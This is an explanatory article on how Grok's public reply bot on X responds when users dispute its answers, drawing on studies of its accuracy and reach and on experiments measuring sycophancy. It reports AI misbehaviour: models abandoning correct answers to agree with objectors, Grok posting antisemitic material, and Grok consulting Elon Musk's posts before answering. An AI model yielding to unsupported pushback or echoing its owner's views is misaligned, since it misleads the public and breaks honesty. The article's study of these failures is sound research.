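# Public correction of AI answers on social media

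## What happens when users dispute an AI answer in a public thread?

A public reply bot is an AI model that posts answers under its own account when users tag it in a social media thread. The best known is xAI's Grok, a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to write text). Grok began answering users who tagged its account, @grok, on X (formerly Twitter) on 7 March 2025. The AI search company Perplexity has a similar account there, AskPerplexity. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) treat X as the exception in *Asking Grok*, because assistants on other platforms, such as Meta AI on Instagram, mostly talk to one user in private. Grok was still posting in November 2026, when Landymore (2026) reported in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* that it had posted criticism of Elon Musk, whose company runs it.

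The bot's answer is a public post, so readers can reply that it is wrong. Such a reply is a challenge, whether or not it includes evidence or a different answer. Challenges might catch errors on a scale that no company could pay for, or they might let the people who complain most determine the answer. The outcome depends on how the model handles objections. xAI, the bot's operator (the company that runs it and can change its instructions, tools or training), has published only some information about this.

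X has another correction system, Community Notes. Volunteer contributors write and rate short corrections, and X shows one under a post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

### From the tag to the dispute

Suppose someone posts a photograph of a city's oldest bridge and writes that it opened in 1874. A second user replies with the tag @grok and the question "Is this true?" That reply is enough to summon the bot. Users can put the tag in a thread's opening post or in any later reply, and about four in five of the requests that Bobek and colleagues collected were replies in an existing thread. Each post on X also has a button that produces an explanation from Grok, but the explanation opens in a chat window on the user's own screen and is not added to the thread (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, *Grok in the Wild*, 2026).

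Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to about 62% of requests in the autumn of 2025. There are several possible reasons for the missing replies. Users who do not pay have tighter limits, and Grok cannot see posts from protected accounts because its own account is an ordinary X account, as Roboin's *Grok not replying on X?* (2026) explains. Users can also restrict who may reply to their posts. Roboin explains that a user can let only Grok reply by limiting replies to mentioned accounts and mentioning no one else. Readers who think Grok's answer is wrong then cannot reply to the post to object.

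Replies are open in the bridge thread, and after Grok answers that the bridge opened in 1878, a third user writes, "Wrong, it was 1874. Check again." At launch, it was unclear whether Grok would respond to a follow-up like this. Grok's own posts assured users that they didn't need to tag it again, but *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, from the German technology site heise online, reports that the site's follow-up that day had received no answer by 5 p.m. Grok has answered follow-ups in later threads. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which a user asks about the side effects of a vaccine preservative, mercury in the body, and whether the US health agency CDC is reliable, and Grok answers each time.

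### What the model has before it

A system prompt is text that an operator places before users' messages to steer a model. In May 2025 xAI published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a repository called grok-prompts. Few large AI companies do this, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. The repository covers both the chat assistant and the @grok bot, according to the company's GitHub page, which is now under the name SpaceXAI.

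Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reprints the bot's prompt from that month in English and Chinese. The prompt implies a two-stage process. The first stage produces an analysis of the post, but the file doesn't include xAI's instructions for that stage. The second stage writes the reply from the user's query and that analysis. xAI tells the model to be "balanced and neutral" and "extremely skeptical", and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. It also tells the model to treat the analysis as a first-pass internet search and not as its own beliefs, to express any uncertainty it has, to stay within 750 characters and to output only the final response.

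In the bridge thread, the query in the second round would presumably be the objection itself, "Wrong, it was 1874. Check again." The template has no separate slot for the bot's first answer, its sources or the rest of the thread, so the analysis would have to include them. xAI also included no rule for disputes, so the model has no instructions on when to search again, keep its answer or withdraw it.

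Earlier posts in a thread clearly do reach the model, and they can strongly shape its answer. In July 2025, after the bot had posted antisemitic material, xAI published an explanation that Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, reproduced on his weblog. xAI partly blamed an instruction to follow the tone and context of the post, which it said had led the bot to prioritize earlier posts in the thread. The May prompt does not show how many earlier posts the model normally receives, or whether they include its own previous reply.

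It is also uncertain whether Grok will search again when somebody disputes an answer. According to X's help page, Grok can decide whether to search public X posts and the web, and neither that page nor xAI's May prompt requires a new search after a dispute. Grok may search again, use material it has already gathered, or rely on its training. X also says it may share a user's profile, posts and interests with xAI to personalise Grok's responses. X does not specify whether this applies in public threads, but if it does, the objector's identity is part of the model's input.

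The published prompts are an incomplete guide to the running system. Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed in July 2025 had never appeared in the repository, which the company updated by hand. In a statement copied on the website *groks instructies*, xAI traced the root cause to code upstream of the bot and said that the language model itself was not at fault. The published prompts do not include that code. xAI also seems to update the repository infrequently. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository's activity, the last change was six months old when the repository was about a year old. The May 2025 text is good evidence of how xAI built the reply step at the time, but much weaker evidence of what the bot runs on now.

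### Did the model check again, or give way?

Suppose Grok answers the third user, "You're right, I apologise. The bridge opened in 1874." At least three things could have produced that reply.

The model may have run a new search, found the date in the city's archive and corrected its answer. This is re-verification, which means checking the disputed claim against evidence again, so that the outcome depends on the evidence and not on who objects. Or the model may have changed the date without checking anything, because somebody complained, which is yielding. It may also have done something in between, searching X, finding the caption under the original photograph and the objector's own post, and counting them as two sources for 1874. In that case it did search, but the results only repeated the claim in dispute.

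The apology reads the same in all three cases. The accuracy of the new date does not show whether the model checked the evidence, since a model that gives way to everyone will sometimes give way to a person who is right. A refusal to change the answer would not show this either. A better test is to change the objection and keep the evidence the same. If Grok would also have apologised and agreed had the third user insisted on 1868, it was yielding, and its correct answer in the first version was luck. An observer of a single thread cannot run this test, because the thread contains only one version of the objection.

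Users who dispute an AI answer sometimes include a link. If the model opens the page and evaluates its content, it is re-verifying its answer, and the user has helped by supplying the source. If it accepts the correction without reading the page, it is relying on the user's claim alone, and a link to an unrelated page would have had the same effect.

Nothing in the bot's May 2025 prompt provides for a correction to hold when someone asks the same question later or in another thread. xAI's prompt for the private chat assistant from the same month describes a memory of a user's earlier conversations, but the bot's prompt has no equivalent. A user who asks about the bridge on Tuesday may well get the answer 1878 again, even if Monday's correction came from a careful search. The correction could carry over through Grok's ability to search X posts, since Monday's thread might appear in the results,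 but that thread also contains the wrong first reply.

### Four routes to a correction

A challenge is only one of the ways in which a wrong answer can be put right.

| Route | Who triggers it | Who decides | What happens to the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge in the thread | Any user who can reply there | The model, under the operator's instructions | It stays, with a second reply further down |
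| Fresh question elsewhere | Any user, in another thread | The model, starting again | It stays, and nothing connects it to the new answer |
| Community Note | A contributor who proposes a note | Raters who usually disagree with each other | It stays, with the note beneath it if raters approve |
| Change by the operator | The operator, sometimes after public complaints | The operator | It stays unless someone removes it; later answers may differ |

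The first two routes rely on the same model that made the mistake to settle the dispute. Asking a fresh question at least keeps the argument in the original thread from influencing the answer, and it is the obvious way to check whether a correction lasts. But a user can also keep rewording the question until the bot gives the desired answer, then share that one.

The model has no part in the decision on a Community Note. The note can go under the user's original claim and, since Grok posts from an ordinary account, presumably under the bot's reply as well. Bobek and colleagues describe a trade-off between speed and validation: the bot answers quickly without any outside check, while a note is backed by human agreement but takes far longer to appear.

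Corrections by the operator have the widest reach because they can change answers beyond a single thread. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. Willison wrote about this on 10 July, then reported that by 15 July xAI had added a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from the model's own analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. An operator can just as quickly make the answers worse or closer to its own preferences.

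Users have few formal ways to start this process. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists a flag icon in Grok's own apps and website for reporting offensive or inaccurate content. For Grok's posts on X, it points to the platform's tools for reporting harmful material, which do not suit a hardly harmful error such as a wrong date for a bridge. A dispute in a thread could in principle also affect future answers, though more slowly, because X says it may share users' interactions with Grok with xAI to train later models. X does not say which disputes have this effect, or whether anyone first checks who was right.

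The first answer can also disappear without any correction. Mei and colleagues could retrieve 85% of the Grok replies in their sample after 48 hours. When they checked some of the missing ones by hand, the post that had summoned the bot was usually gone too. It seems that the person who asked the question can remove the bot's answer by deleting their own post, regardless of how the dispute is going.

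### How a public thread differs from a private chat

In a private chat, the same person asks the question and objects to the answer, but in the bridge thread these are different people, and the person who wrote the caption also has a stake in the result. A model that tends to agree with users can't agree with everyone here, because any concession to the objector contradicts an answer that another user asked for and may already have believed. Mei and colleagues found Grok in several roles that fit such disputes, including "truth arbiter", where it decides a question that several users contest, and "adversary", where it takes a position against a user.

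Migliarini and colleagues argue that users on a public platform manage an identity in front of others, which gives them reasons to perform that they would not have in a private chat. Someone who writes "check again" may want the right date, but may equally want a public concession to use against an opponent, and readers cannot always tell which from the wording.

The typical dispute is probably one user arguing with the bot while a few others watch. The 182,707 threads that Migliarini and colleagues gathered between March and early October 2025 average six posts each, compared with about two and a half turns per conversation in WildChat, a large collection of private chats with OpenAI's models. But that average includes posts that people wrote to each other, and a few enormous threads raise it. The most common length is three posts, and in most threads the participants hardly reply to one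 another.

Because these disputes are public, researchers outside the AI companies can also study them. They can collect the question, the answer, the objection and the second answer from X, whereas private chats are mostly kept in company logs. However, the posts don't show whether the bot ran a search before it apologised.

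## How accurate, how visible and how often disputed are the bot's answers?

Researchers have used public posts to estimate how often Grok's answers are right, how many people see them and how often users dispute them. These figures determine how much good public challenges can do. If users challenge 1,000 answers, 200 of which are wrong, and Grok abandons 10% of its correct answers (its loss rate), it loses 80 correct answers. It must correct at least 40% of the wrong ones (its repair rate) to break even. If half the answers were wrong, a repair rate of 10% would be enough. Challenges are therefore riskier when the bot is usually right, and they can't happen if nobody reads the answer.

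### How accurate are the answers?

"Is this true?" was the message users sent Grok most often in its first six months on X, according to *Grok is this true?* in Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, gathered 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that users made to Grok and Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, and most concerned politics, economics and current events. The September 2026 revision of the paper has two more authors and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, give its count as 1,555,275 requests. They also took a 10% sample of requests from January and February 2026 that contained one of four set phrases. The sample held 47,899 requests, which implies a total of nearly half a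 million in those two months.

Users who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite is true of Perplexity. Renault and colleagues also found that users from both parties ask more often about posts by Republicans, and that both bots more often rate those posts inaccurate. Many of Grok's unfavourable verdicts therefore probably go against the party its users tend to support, which is one likely source of objections.

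The team measured accuracy by comparing the bots' verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers. In the February 2026 version, which uses 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, significantly more often than either bot agreed with them. The September version uses 188 posts and three fact-checkers whom the team hired. Wack and Warren report that in this version Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

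The gap shrank from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4. More than half of that change came from the fact-checkers, who agreed with each other less on the larger set of posts. With only 100 posts, chance can move such percentages by several points. The model may also matter, since in the February version, Grok models that the team accessed through xAI's programming interface (API) agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Wack and Warren do not specify whether the 57.9% describes the bot's posts or Grok 3 accessed through the API.

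In the newest result, Grok 3 agreed with a professional fact-checker roughly as often as another professional would (57.9% compared with 59.3%). The remaining 42% is not Grok 3's error rate, because some of the disagreements are the fact-checkers' errors or reasonable differences of judgement. A bot could also score higher than 59.3%, since one that was always right would disagree with a fact-checker only when the fact-checker was wrong.

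The two bots agreed with each other on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other false. The remaining third were milder disagreements, presumably such as one bot rating a claim "true" and the other "partly true".

Wack and Warren found much closer agreement in early 2026. They sampled 600 requests, split evenly among Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts, and had a Perplexity model with web search judge the same claims. When the Perplexity model could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. These figures leave out the mixed verdicts, where milder disagreements are most likely, so they do not show that Grok improved by 30 points. Two models that search the same web can also make the same mistake. But the check makes it unlikely that Grok was just confirming whatever users showed it. Among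 the 24,439 posts for which Wack and Warren had an answer, Grok judged 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the rest.

Readers who want to check an answer often get little help from it. Only 30.4% of the answers in Wack and Warren's data named a source or included a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. A user who doubted Grok's date for the bridge would usually have to find the city's archive on their own.

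Grok has made some of its most conspicuous errors on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict. It found that Grok was inconsistent and struggled to recognise AI-generated media and to tell whether an account belonged to the Iranian government. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists later errors about the Bondi Beach attack in Sydney, the killing of Alex Pretti and US strikes on Iran, but Mantzarlis thinks Grok's assessments may be right more often than wrong over large numbers of posts. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during that year's Middle East conflict, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered accurately, citing professional fact-checkers.

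These errors matter because people believe the answers. Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 participants in the United States. Reading an AI fact-check changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' reactions depended on their party when they knew the answer came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Someone who distrusts Grok and disputes its answer may therefore be reacting to its name as well as to the answer.

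### Which Grok do the figures describe?

xAI has replaced the model behind the bot at least once since the launch, and the main datasets come from different periods.

| Source | Period | Data | Grok version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobek and colleagues | March to May 2025 | 169,137 requests with Grok's replies | Presumably Grok 3 |
| Renault and colleagues | February to September 2025 | 1,555,275 fact-checking requests in the newest version | Grok 3 for the newest accuracy figure |
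| Migliarini and colleagues | March to early October 2025 | 182,707 threads | Presumably Grok 3, then Grok 4 |
| Mei and colleagues | August to November 2025 | 41,735 interactions | Grok 4 |
| Wack and Warren | January and February 2026 | 47,899 requests | Not stated |

The best comparison between the bot and professional fact-checkers used a model that xAI has since replaced. The change came in early August 2025, when xAI made Grok 4 available to all X users, according to Mei and colleagues.

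Tests of newer versions cover the chatbot, not the bot's replies in threads. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested several chatbots with questions about the US elections. Grok 4.3 gave accurate, specific and complete information in 66% of its responses, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By this strict standard, a correct answer that left out a deadline would fail. Results from one product may not apply to another. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested models through their APIs because it could not tell which versions people were using in apps or online.

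### How many people see an answer?

Most of Grok's public answers get few views. Mei and colleagues collected English-language interactions and checked Grok's replies 48 hours later. Half of the replies had 20 views or fewer, 75.2% had no likes and 56.9% had no replies. Some of those views presumably came from the person who had asked and from others already in the conversation. The posts that opened the threads had a median of 39,304 views.

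Part of the difference comes from timing. Users called on Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the opening post, when most readers had probably moved on. They also had fewer followers than the people who started the threads. About half of the interactions took place below the first level of replies, where fewer people are likely to look.

Bobek and colleagues found similar results in the bot's first months. The median reply had 44 impressions, X's measure of how often a post appears on someone's screen, and no likes, reposts or replies. The drop from 44 to 20 does not show that Grok's audience shrank, because one sample includes all languages and the other only English, and the posts may have been different ages when each team counted.

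Migliarini and colleagues estimate that Grok receives 37.5% fewer replies than people do in the same threads, but this figure is less secure. They left out each thread's opening post, took the logarithm of every other post's reply count plus one, and fitted a statistical model that compares Grok with human authors while giving each thread its own baseline. The model's coefficient for Grok was −0.470, and e^−0.470 is about 0.625, which gives the 37.5% reduction. Strictly, this reduction applies to the reply count plus one, not the reply count itself.

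The bigger problem is how the team collected the posts. They started from Grok's replies and worked upwards, from each post to the one it answered. Every human post they found this way therefore had at least one reply, whereas the Grok post at the bottom of the chain could have none.

The comparison of replies counts Grok's own answer as a reply to the user who asked for it. In the simplest case, a user replies to an opening post with a question for Grok, Grok answers and nobody writes anything more. The user's question then has one reply and Grok's answer has none. On the model's scale the difference is ln 2 − ln 1, or about 0.693, which converts to a 50% reduction even though no person has replied to either post. The raw averages, 4.48 replies for people and 2.55 for Grok, also include Grok's own replies. People may well be less inclined to reply to a bot, but the size of that effect can't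 be measured from this comparison. The gap in likes, which the collection method affects less directly, was only 8.3%.

### How often do users dispute an answer?

Mei and colleagues used an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to categorise the interactions they studied. It labelled 13.5% as debates with Grok and 7.9% as criticism of Grok's behaviour. An interaction could have several labels, and 78% of the criticism was also labelled as debate, so about 15% of interactions had at least one of the two labels.

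In many of these debates, users are not trying to correct a fact. Mei and colleagues read a smaller sample closely and found that some users opposed Grok because it had sided with someone else in the thread. Others wanted to correct an error or a bias, often because Grok did not know about recent events, and a few enjoyed a civil argument. Some critics complained that Grok serves Elon Musk, that it parrots the mainstream media or that X has censored it. A complaint such as "You only say that because Musk owns you" publicly attacks an answer without giving the model a fact to check.

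Gemini's labels also agreed only imperfectly with the researchers' own, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Gemini sometimes mislabeled debates as information-seeking or fact-checking, so the true share of debates may be higher than 13.5%. This happened particularly when the two sides were exchanging disputed facts, and those exchanges are the closest to a factual challenge.

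The 13.5% figure also doesn't measure the share of Grok's answers that users disputed. Each interaction in the sample consists of a user's post and Grok's reply to it, with earlier posts for context, so a reader who writes "wrong" under an answer appears as a debater only if Grok responds. One user can also produce many debates over a single answer. The reply counts provide a firmer limit. After two days, 56.9% of Grok's answers had no replies, so at most 43.1% could have received a challenge as a direct reply by then. Many of those replies must have been thanks, jokes or further questions.

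Bobek and colleagues classify a similar share of requests, 12.5%, as debate, but they define it differently. Their category includes asking Grok "Who is right?" and whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer. Debate made up 18.6% of requests from users who appeared in their data more than once, compared with 10.3% from users who appeared once. This suggests that a fairly small group of persistent users does a disproportionate share of the arguing.

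They also found that 76.8% of users made only one request. This figure probably understates repeated use, because a random sample will often include only one of a frequent user's posts.

Grok posted about 13,000 replies an hour on average in the autumn of 2025, or some 2.2 million a week. If debates were as common in other languages as in English, there were roughly 300,000 debates a week. Mei and colleagues observed that Grok often defended its answers in such debates.

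### Do people argue less when the correction comes from Grok?

Low dispute rates could mean that people accept a correction more readily from a bot than from another user. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote in their own words with 50 that called on or cited Grok. The corrections concerned five kinds of false claim, including election denial, vaccine claims and stories that mass shootings were staged. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who used Grok.

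The contrast held for all five topics. Vaccine claims had the most hostile replies, with attacks on nine of the ten human corrections. But Caramancion counted only attacks on the person making the correction. An insult aimed at Grok would not count, nor would a reply that disputed the correction without attacking the user who asked for it, such as "your robot is lying" or a polite reply that Grok had the facts wrong.

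The selection rules may also have widened the gap. Caramancion included only corrections that had received at least one reply, and the stated rules don't exclude Grok's own answer from counting as that reply. A user who asked "@grok is this true?" and got an answer only from Grok could therefore be included with no chance of being attacked, while every human correction needed a reply from someone. People who write corrections themselves may also use a sharper tone. The study is reasonable evidence that using Grok spares the user some hostility, but it does not measure whether Grok's answers are correct or whether readers accept them.

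### Where the crowd gathers

Few people see most of Grok's answers. In Mei and colleagues' data, the median reply had 20 views, but a small number of replies with far larger audiences raised the mean to 147. Those replies averaged fewer than one like each, compared with 38.8 in Migliarini and colleagues' dataset. Likes can accumulate over time, but much of the difference probably comes from the busier threads in the second dataset. Migliarini and colleagues warn that their method may favour active or controversial topics. Answers in threads like these receive far more public scrutiny than the usual answer does.

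A viral post does not guarantee that many people will examine the same answer. When dozens of users ask Grok about one post, it replies to each of them separately, so potential objectors are scattered across dozens of replies. Mantzarlis's publication, Indicator, runs a public tracker of the posts that attract the most requests, which lists the number of fact-checks requested for each post and shows one representative reply. A mistake in another reply could easily go unnoticed, and a successful objection to one reply does not change the others.

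Large crowds and Grok's worst errors are most likely to coincide during breaking news, and some of those errors have drawn objections from very prominent people. Mantzarlis notes that X's own head of product has corrected Grok in public. Ordinary users may find it harder to get a response at such moments. Wack and Warren report that by October 2026, Grok was answering only paying X Premium subscribers when demand was high. Other users could still post objections for people to read, but Grok would not reply.

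## Does a model re-check its answer when one user objects?

In an experiment, researchers can send different objections to identical copies of a conversation, which someone reading a single thread cannot do. Much of this research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, even when that person is wrong.

A user in the bridge thread could object in three ways. The user could express doubt by asking "Are you sure?", which gives the model no new information about the bridge. The user could assert another answer, such as "It was 1874", which the model can compare with what it already knows. Or the user could offer evidence, such as a passage from the city's archive, and the model could check both dates against it. The researchers tested models directly, without live web search, so none of the results below come from the @grok account, although one team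 included xAI's Grok 4.3.

### When does a challenge raise accuracy?

Call the share of disputed answers that start out correct *a*, the loss rate *c* and the repair rate *r*. The correct answers that survive a challenge make up *a*(1 − *c*) of the total, and the repaired ones make up (1 − *a*)*r*. Accuracy after the challenge is therefore

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

and the challenge helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* exceeds *ac*. Suppose 80% of the disputed answers are right, and the model abandons 15% of its right answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.68 + 0.06 = 0.74. The model is twice as likely to repair an error as to abandon a correct answer, but it has four times as many correct answers to lose.

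Rearranging the condition gives *a* < *r*/(*r* + *c*). With these rates, challenges raise accuracy as long as fewer than two-thirds of the disputed answers are initially right. For example, accuracy would rise from 60% to 63%.

Here *a* describes only the answers that people dispute, which may differ from the bot's answers in general. If users object mostly to real errors, *a* will be low even for an accurate bot, and challenges will help. But users may also object to answers they dislike for partisan reasons. None of the Grok datasets described above gives *a* for disputed answers.

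The repair rate also depends on whether the objector knows the right answer. Someone who disputes a wrong date may propose another wrong date. In most experiments, the objector always has the right answer when the model is wrong, so the measured repair rate is closer to an upper limit. If only half of the people who dispute a wrong answer knew the right one, the rate would be roughly half as high.

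### Bare doubt

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the act of objecting from the answer an objector supplies. Tran asked models short trivia questions, then continued each conversation with one of several messages. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 119 of 200 questions right at first.

| Second message | Correct answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Accuracy afterwards |
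|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 5 | 0 | 57.0% |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 | 30.0% |
| A wrong answer, plainly stated | 77 | 1 | 21.5% |
| A wrong answer, with a statement that the model erred | 30 | 0 | 44.5% |
| The right answer, plainly stated | 10 | 57 | 83.0% |
| The right answer, with a statement that the model erred | 15 | 65 | 84.5% |

When a user expressed doubt without giving a reason, the model abandoned 60% of its right answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones, which halved its accuracy. At those rates, a challenge would improve accuracy only if fewer than one in five of the disputed answers were right. The model behaved as though the user had told it to pick a different answer, and the new answer was usually wrong.

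Asking again did almost no harm, but it didn't help either. Tran kept asking the 81 questions that the model still got wrong after one repeated request, and by the fifth turn the model had corrected two of them. Asking only the original question in a new chat corrected none, so starting a new thread does not fix a stable error in a model without search. In replications on four models, every message that did not include an answer corrected fewer than 15% of such errors.

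These are small models by current standards, and larger ones differ widely. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each replay they kept the question and the first answer and changed only the user's next line. Some answers change on a second request even when nobody has objected, so they also ran a version without that line and counted only the difference between the two.

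When a user mildly disputed a verdict on a short moral dilemma without naming an alternative, the verdicts of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted by 21.7 percentage points and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini by 4.7. When the user stated the opposite verdict with some confidence, the shifts were 13.1 points for Haiku and 38.1 for GPT-5 mini. Across ten of the models, the average rank correlation between the two kinds of objection was −0.01, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. A model that keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?" may therefore still change it when told "It was 1874". The dilemmas had no agreed right answer, so these figures don't measure error.

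### Another answer, with or without a reason

In Tran's test, the model corrected 57 of 81 errors when plainly told the right answer, but it also gave up 77 of 119 correct answers when plainly told a wrong one. Most of the apparent losses after a right answer came from the scoring, since the first answer had been right under looser matching. Everyday rewording made little difference. A tentative "I think it's" followed by the right answer worked, but "I think you might be off" did not.

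Not every model accepts whatever answer the user supplies. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, started with about 140 correct answers out of 200. It abandoned eight of them when the user argued for a wrong answer, but corrected 50 of its roughly 60 errors when the user gave the right one. Phi-4 could presumably recognise many correct answers that it had failed to produce. A public reply bot should behave this way, and the result shows that a model can keep most of its correct answers when challenged and still correct most of its errors.

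Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured both rates for eight models on multiple-choice questions from five collections. They chose questions on which two models disagreed and presented one model's answer as a user's objection to the other's, so the objections were ordinary model answers, not arguments written to mislead. The model under test was right about half the time, and whenever it was wrong, the objector was right. The last two columns of the table apply the accounting to the study's average rates.

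| Form of the objection | Loss rate | Repair rate | Accuracy after, from 50% | Accuracy after, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 59% | 38% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 42.5% | 64.5% | 61% | 59% |
| The other model's full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 61% | 57% |
| The other answer alone, with a formal request to assess it | 16.4% | 31.7% | 58% | 73% |

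Every form of objection raises the accuracy of a model that is right half the time but lowers that of a model that is right 80% of the time. The last column is an illustration, because a model that accurate would probably also change its answers less often. It still shows why a high repair rate can mislead, since "The answer should be C" repaired nearly every error but would more than halve the better model's accuracy.

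How a user presents an alternative answer can greatly affect whether a model switches to it, but rhetoric around the alternative seems to add little. In Kim and Khashabi's study, the bare alternative "C" replaced 16.4% of correct answers when a formal request asked the model to weigh it against its earlier analysis, and 75.7% when the user just said what the answer should be. A model may read the second wording as an instruction. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) kept the sentence that pushed the wrong answer and varied only the words before it. Models adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations when the user simply repeated it, 12.9% when the user added a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority, and 13.2% when the user added an emotional appeal.

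Repeated pushback also added few lasting concessions. The user in these conversations pushed back three times, and 84.0% of the concessions that remained at the end had begun after the first pushback.

### Arguments and evidence

An argument can persuade a model even when the user shows no displeasure. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options in 2,052 multiple-choice questions. They then showed each argument to a model that had answered correctly, adding only that this reasoning supported another choice. Models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%.

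Longer arguments were no more effective on average. One-sentence arguments changed 48.4% of the answers and ten-sentence arguments changed 50.2%. Kim and Khashabi had found that more reasoning persuaded models more, so the effect seems to vary by model. The subject of the question mattered more than the length of the argument. Models abandoned 20.9% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics, where the argument can be checked, and 80.8% on moral disputes.

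Two of the team's variations resemble tactics that a user on X could try. Telling a model that it had written the opposing argument in an earlier session raised the rate for every model, by 7.1 points on average. A user could do something similar by quoting Grok's answer from another thread. When the team used the argument that had changed the most models' answers for each question, the average rate rose from 50.2% to 61.5%. The team did not test whether good arguments correct wrong answers, so its figures show only how often models abandon correct ones.

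Models are especially vulnerable to convincing mistakes. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), wrong justifications taken from models' own earlier answers cut average performance by 34%, compared with 11% and 7% for two other ways of presenting a wrong suggestion. Kim and Khashabi, however, found that models were somewhat sensitive to the quality of an argument. When they had another model score the arguments, successful ones were slightly better than the reasoning they displaced, while unsuccessful ones were clearly worse.

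Models also respond to the apparent source of a claim. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) attached the same wrong answer to different sources. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave that answer more often when it came from the user than from an unnamed third party, but far more often still when it came from experts, reference works or lookup tools. Favoring those sources would be sensible if the models could tell that they were real, but a user's report that a lookup tool had returned the answer moved most of the models nearly as much as an actual result from the tool. In the bridge thread, writing "the city archive lists 1874" might therefore have much of the effect of showing the model the archive's page, even if no such page exists.

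Framing can also weaken the effect of real evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small open models notes that supported the right answer. When the notes were labelled "reference note", the models corrected 54% to 64% of wrong answers on average, depending on the model. When the same text began with "I think", they corrected 40% to 56%, which suggests they were not judging the content alone.

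### Checking, deferring and pretending to check

Yang and colleagues tested when a model can check what a user tells it. They wrote 200 questions, pushed a chosen answer in three successive messages using 13 kinds of pressure, and collected 103,939 replies. Eight models answered with reasoning switched off, so they could not work through a problem privately before replying. Two of them also answered with reasoning at its maximum.

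The logic puzzles provide an exact measure of how hard the user's answer is to check. Each puzzle lists clues about, say, who owns which pet, and a computer program calculates the smallest number of clues needed to refute the user's wrong answer. When one clue was enough, the models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations. When 12 or 16 clues were needed, they did so in 48.0%. For well-established facts, which a model can check in one step, the figure was 1.3%. Models that rejected the wrong answer on the easy puzzles often quoted the clue that contradicted it, which suggests that they had checked the answer rather than simply refused to change their own.

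Models often had no correct answer to give up when they conceded on hard puzzles. Yang and colleagues used each model's first answers in other runs to judge whether it could solve a puzzle. On the deep puzzles, which need at least four clues, models adopted the user's answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve and in 35.5% about puzzles they could not. The 3.5% counts as a loss, but most of the 35.5% replaced one wrong answer with another. A benchmark that reports a single rate of agreement with the user would combine these outcomes. The experiment gives no repair rate because the user was always wrong on questions with a known answer.

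With maximum reasoning, the share of concessions on deep puzzles fell from 19.2% to 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and from 12.5% to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models also solved nearly all of the puzzles before anyone objected, with Luna's share rising from 24.4% to 98.1%. Claude's improvement is smaller than it looks because some of its replies on the largest puzzles exceeded the length limit. In conversations that it completed under both settings, its concessions fell by 7.8 points.

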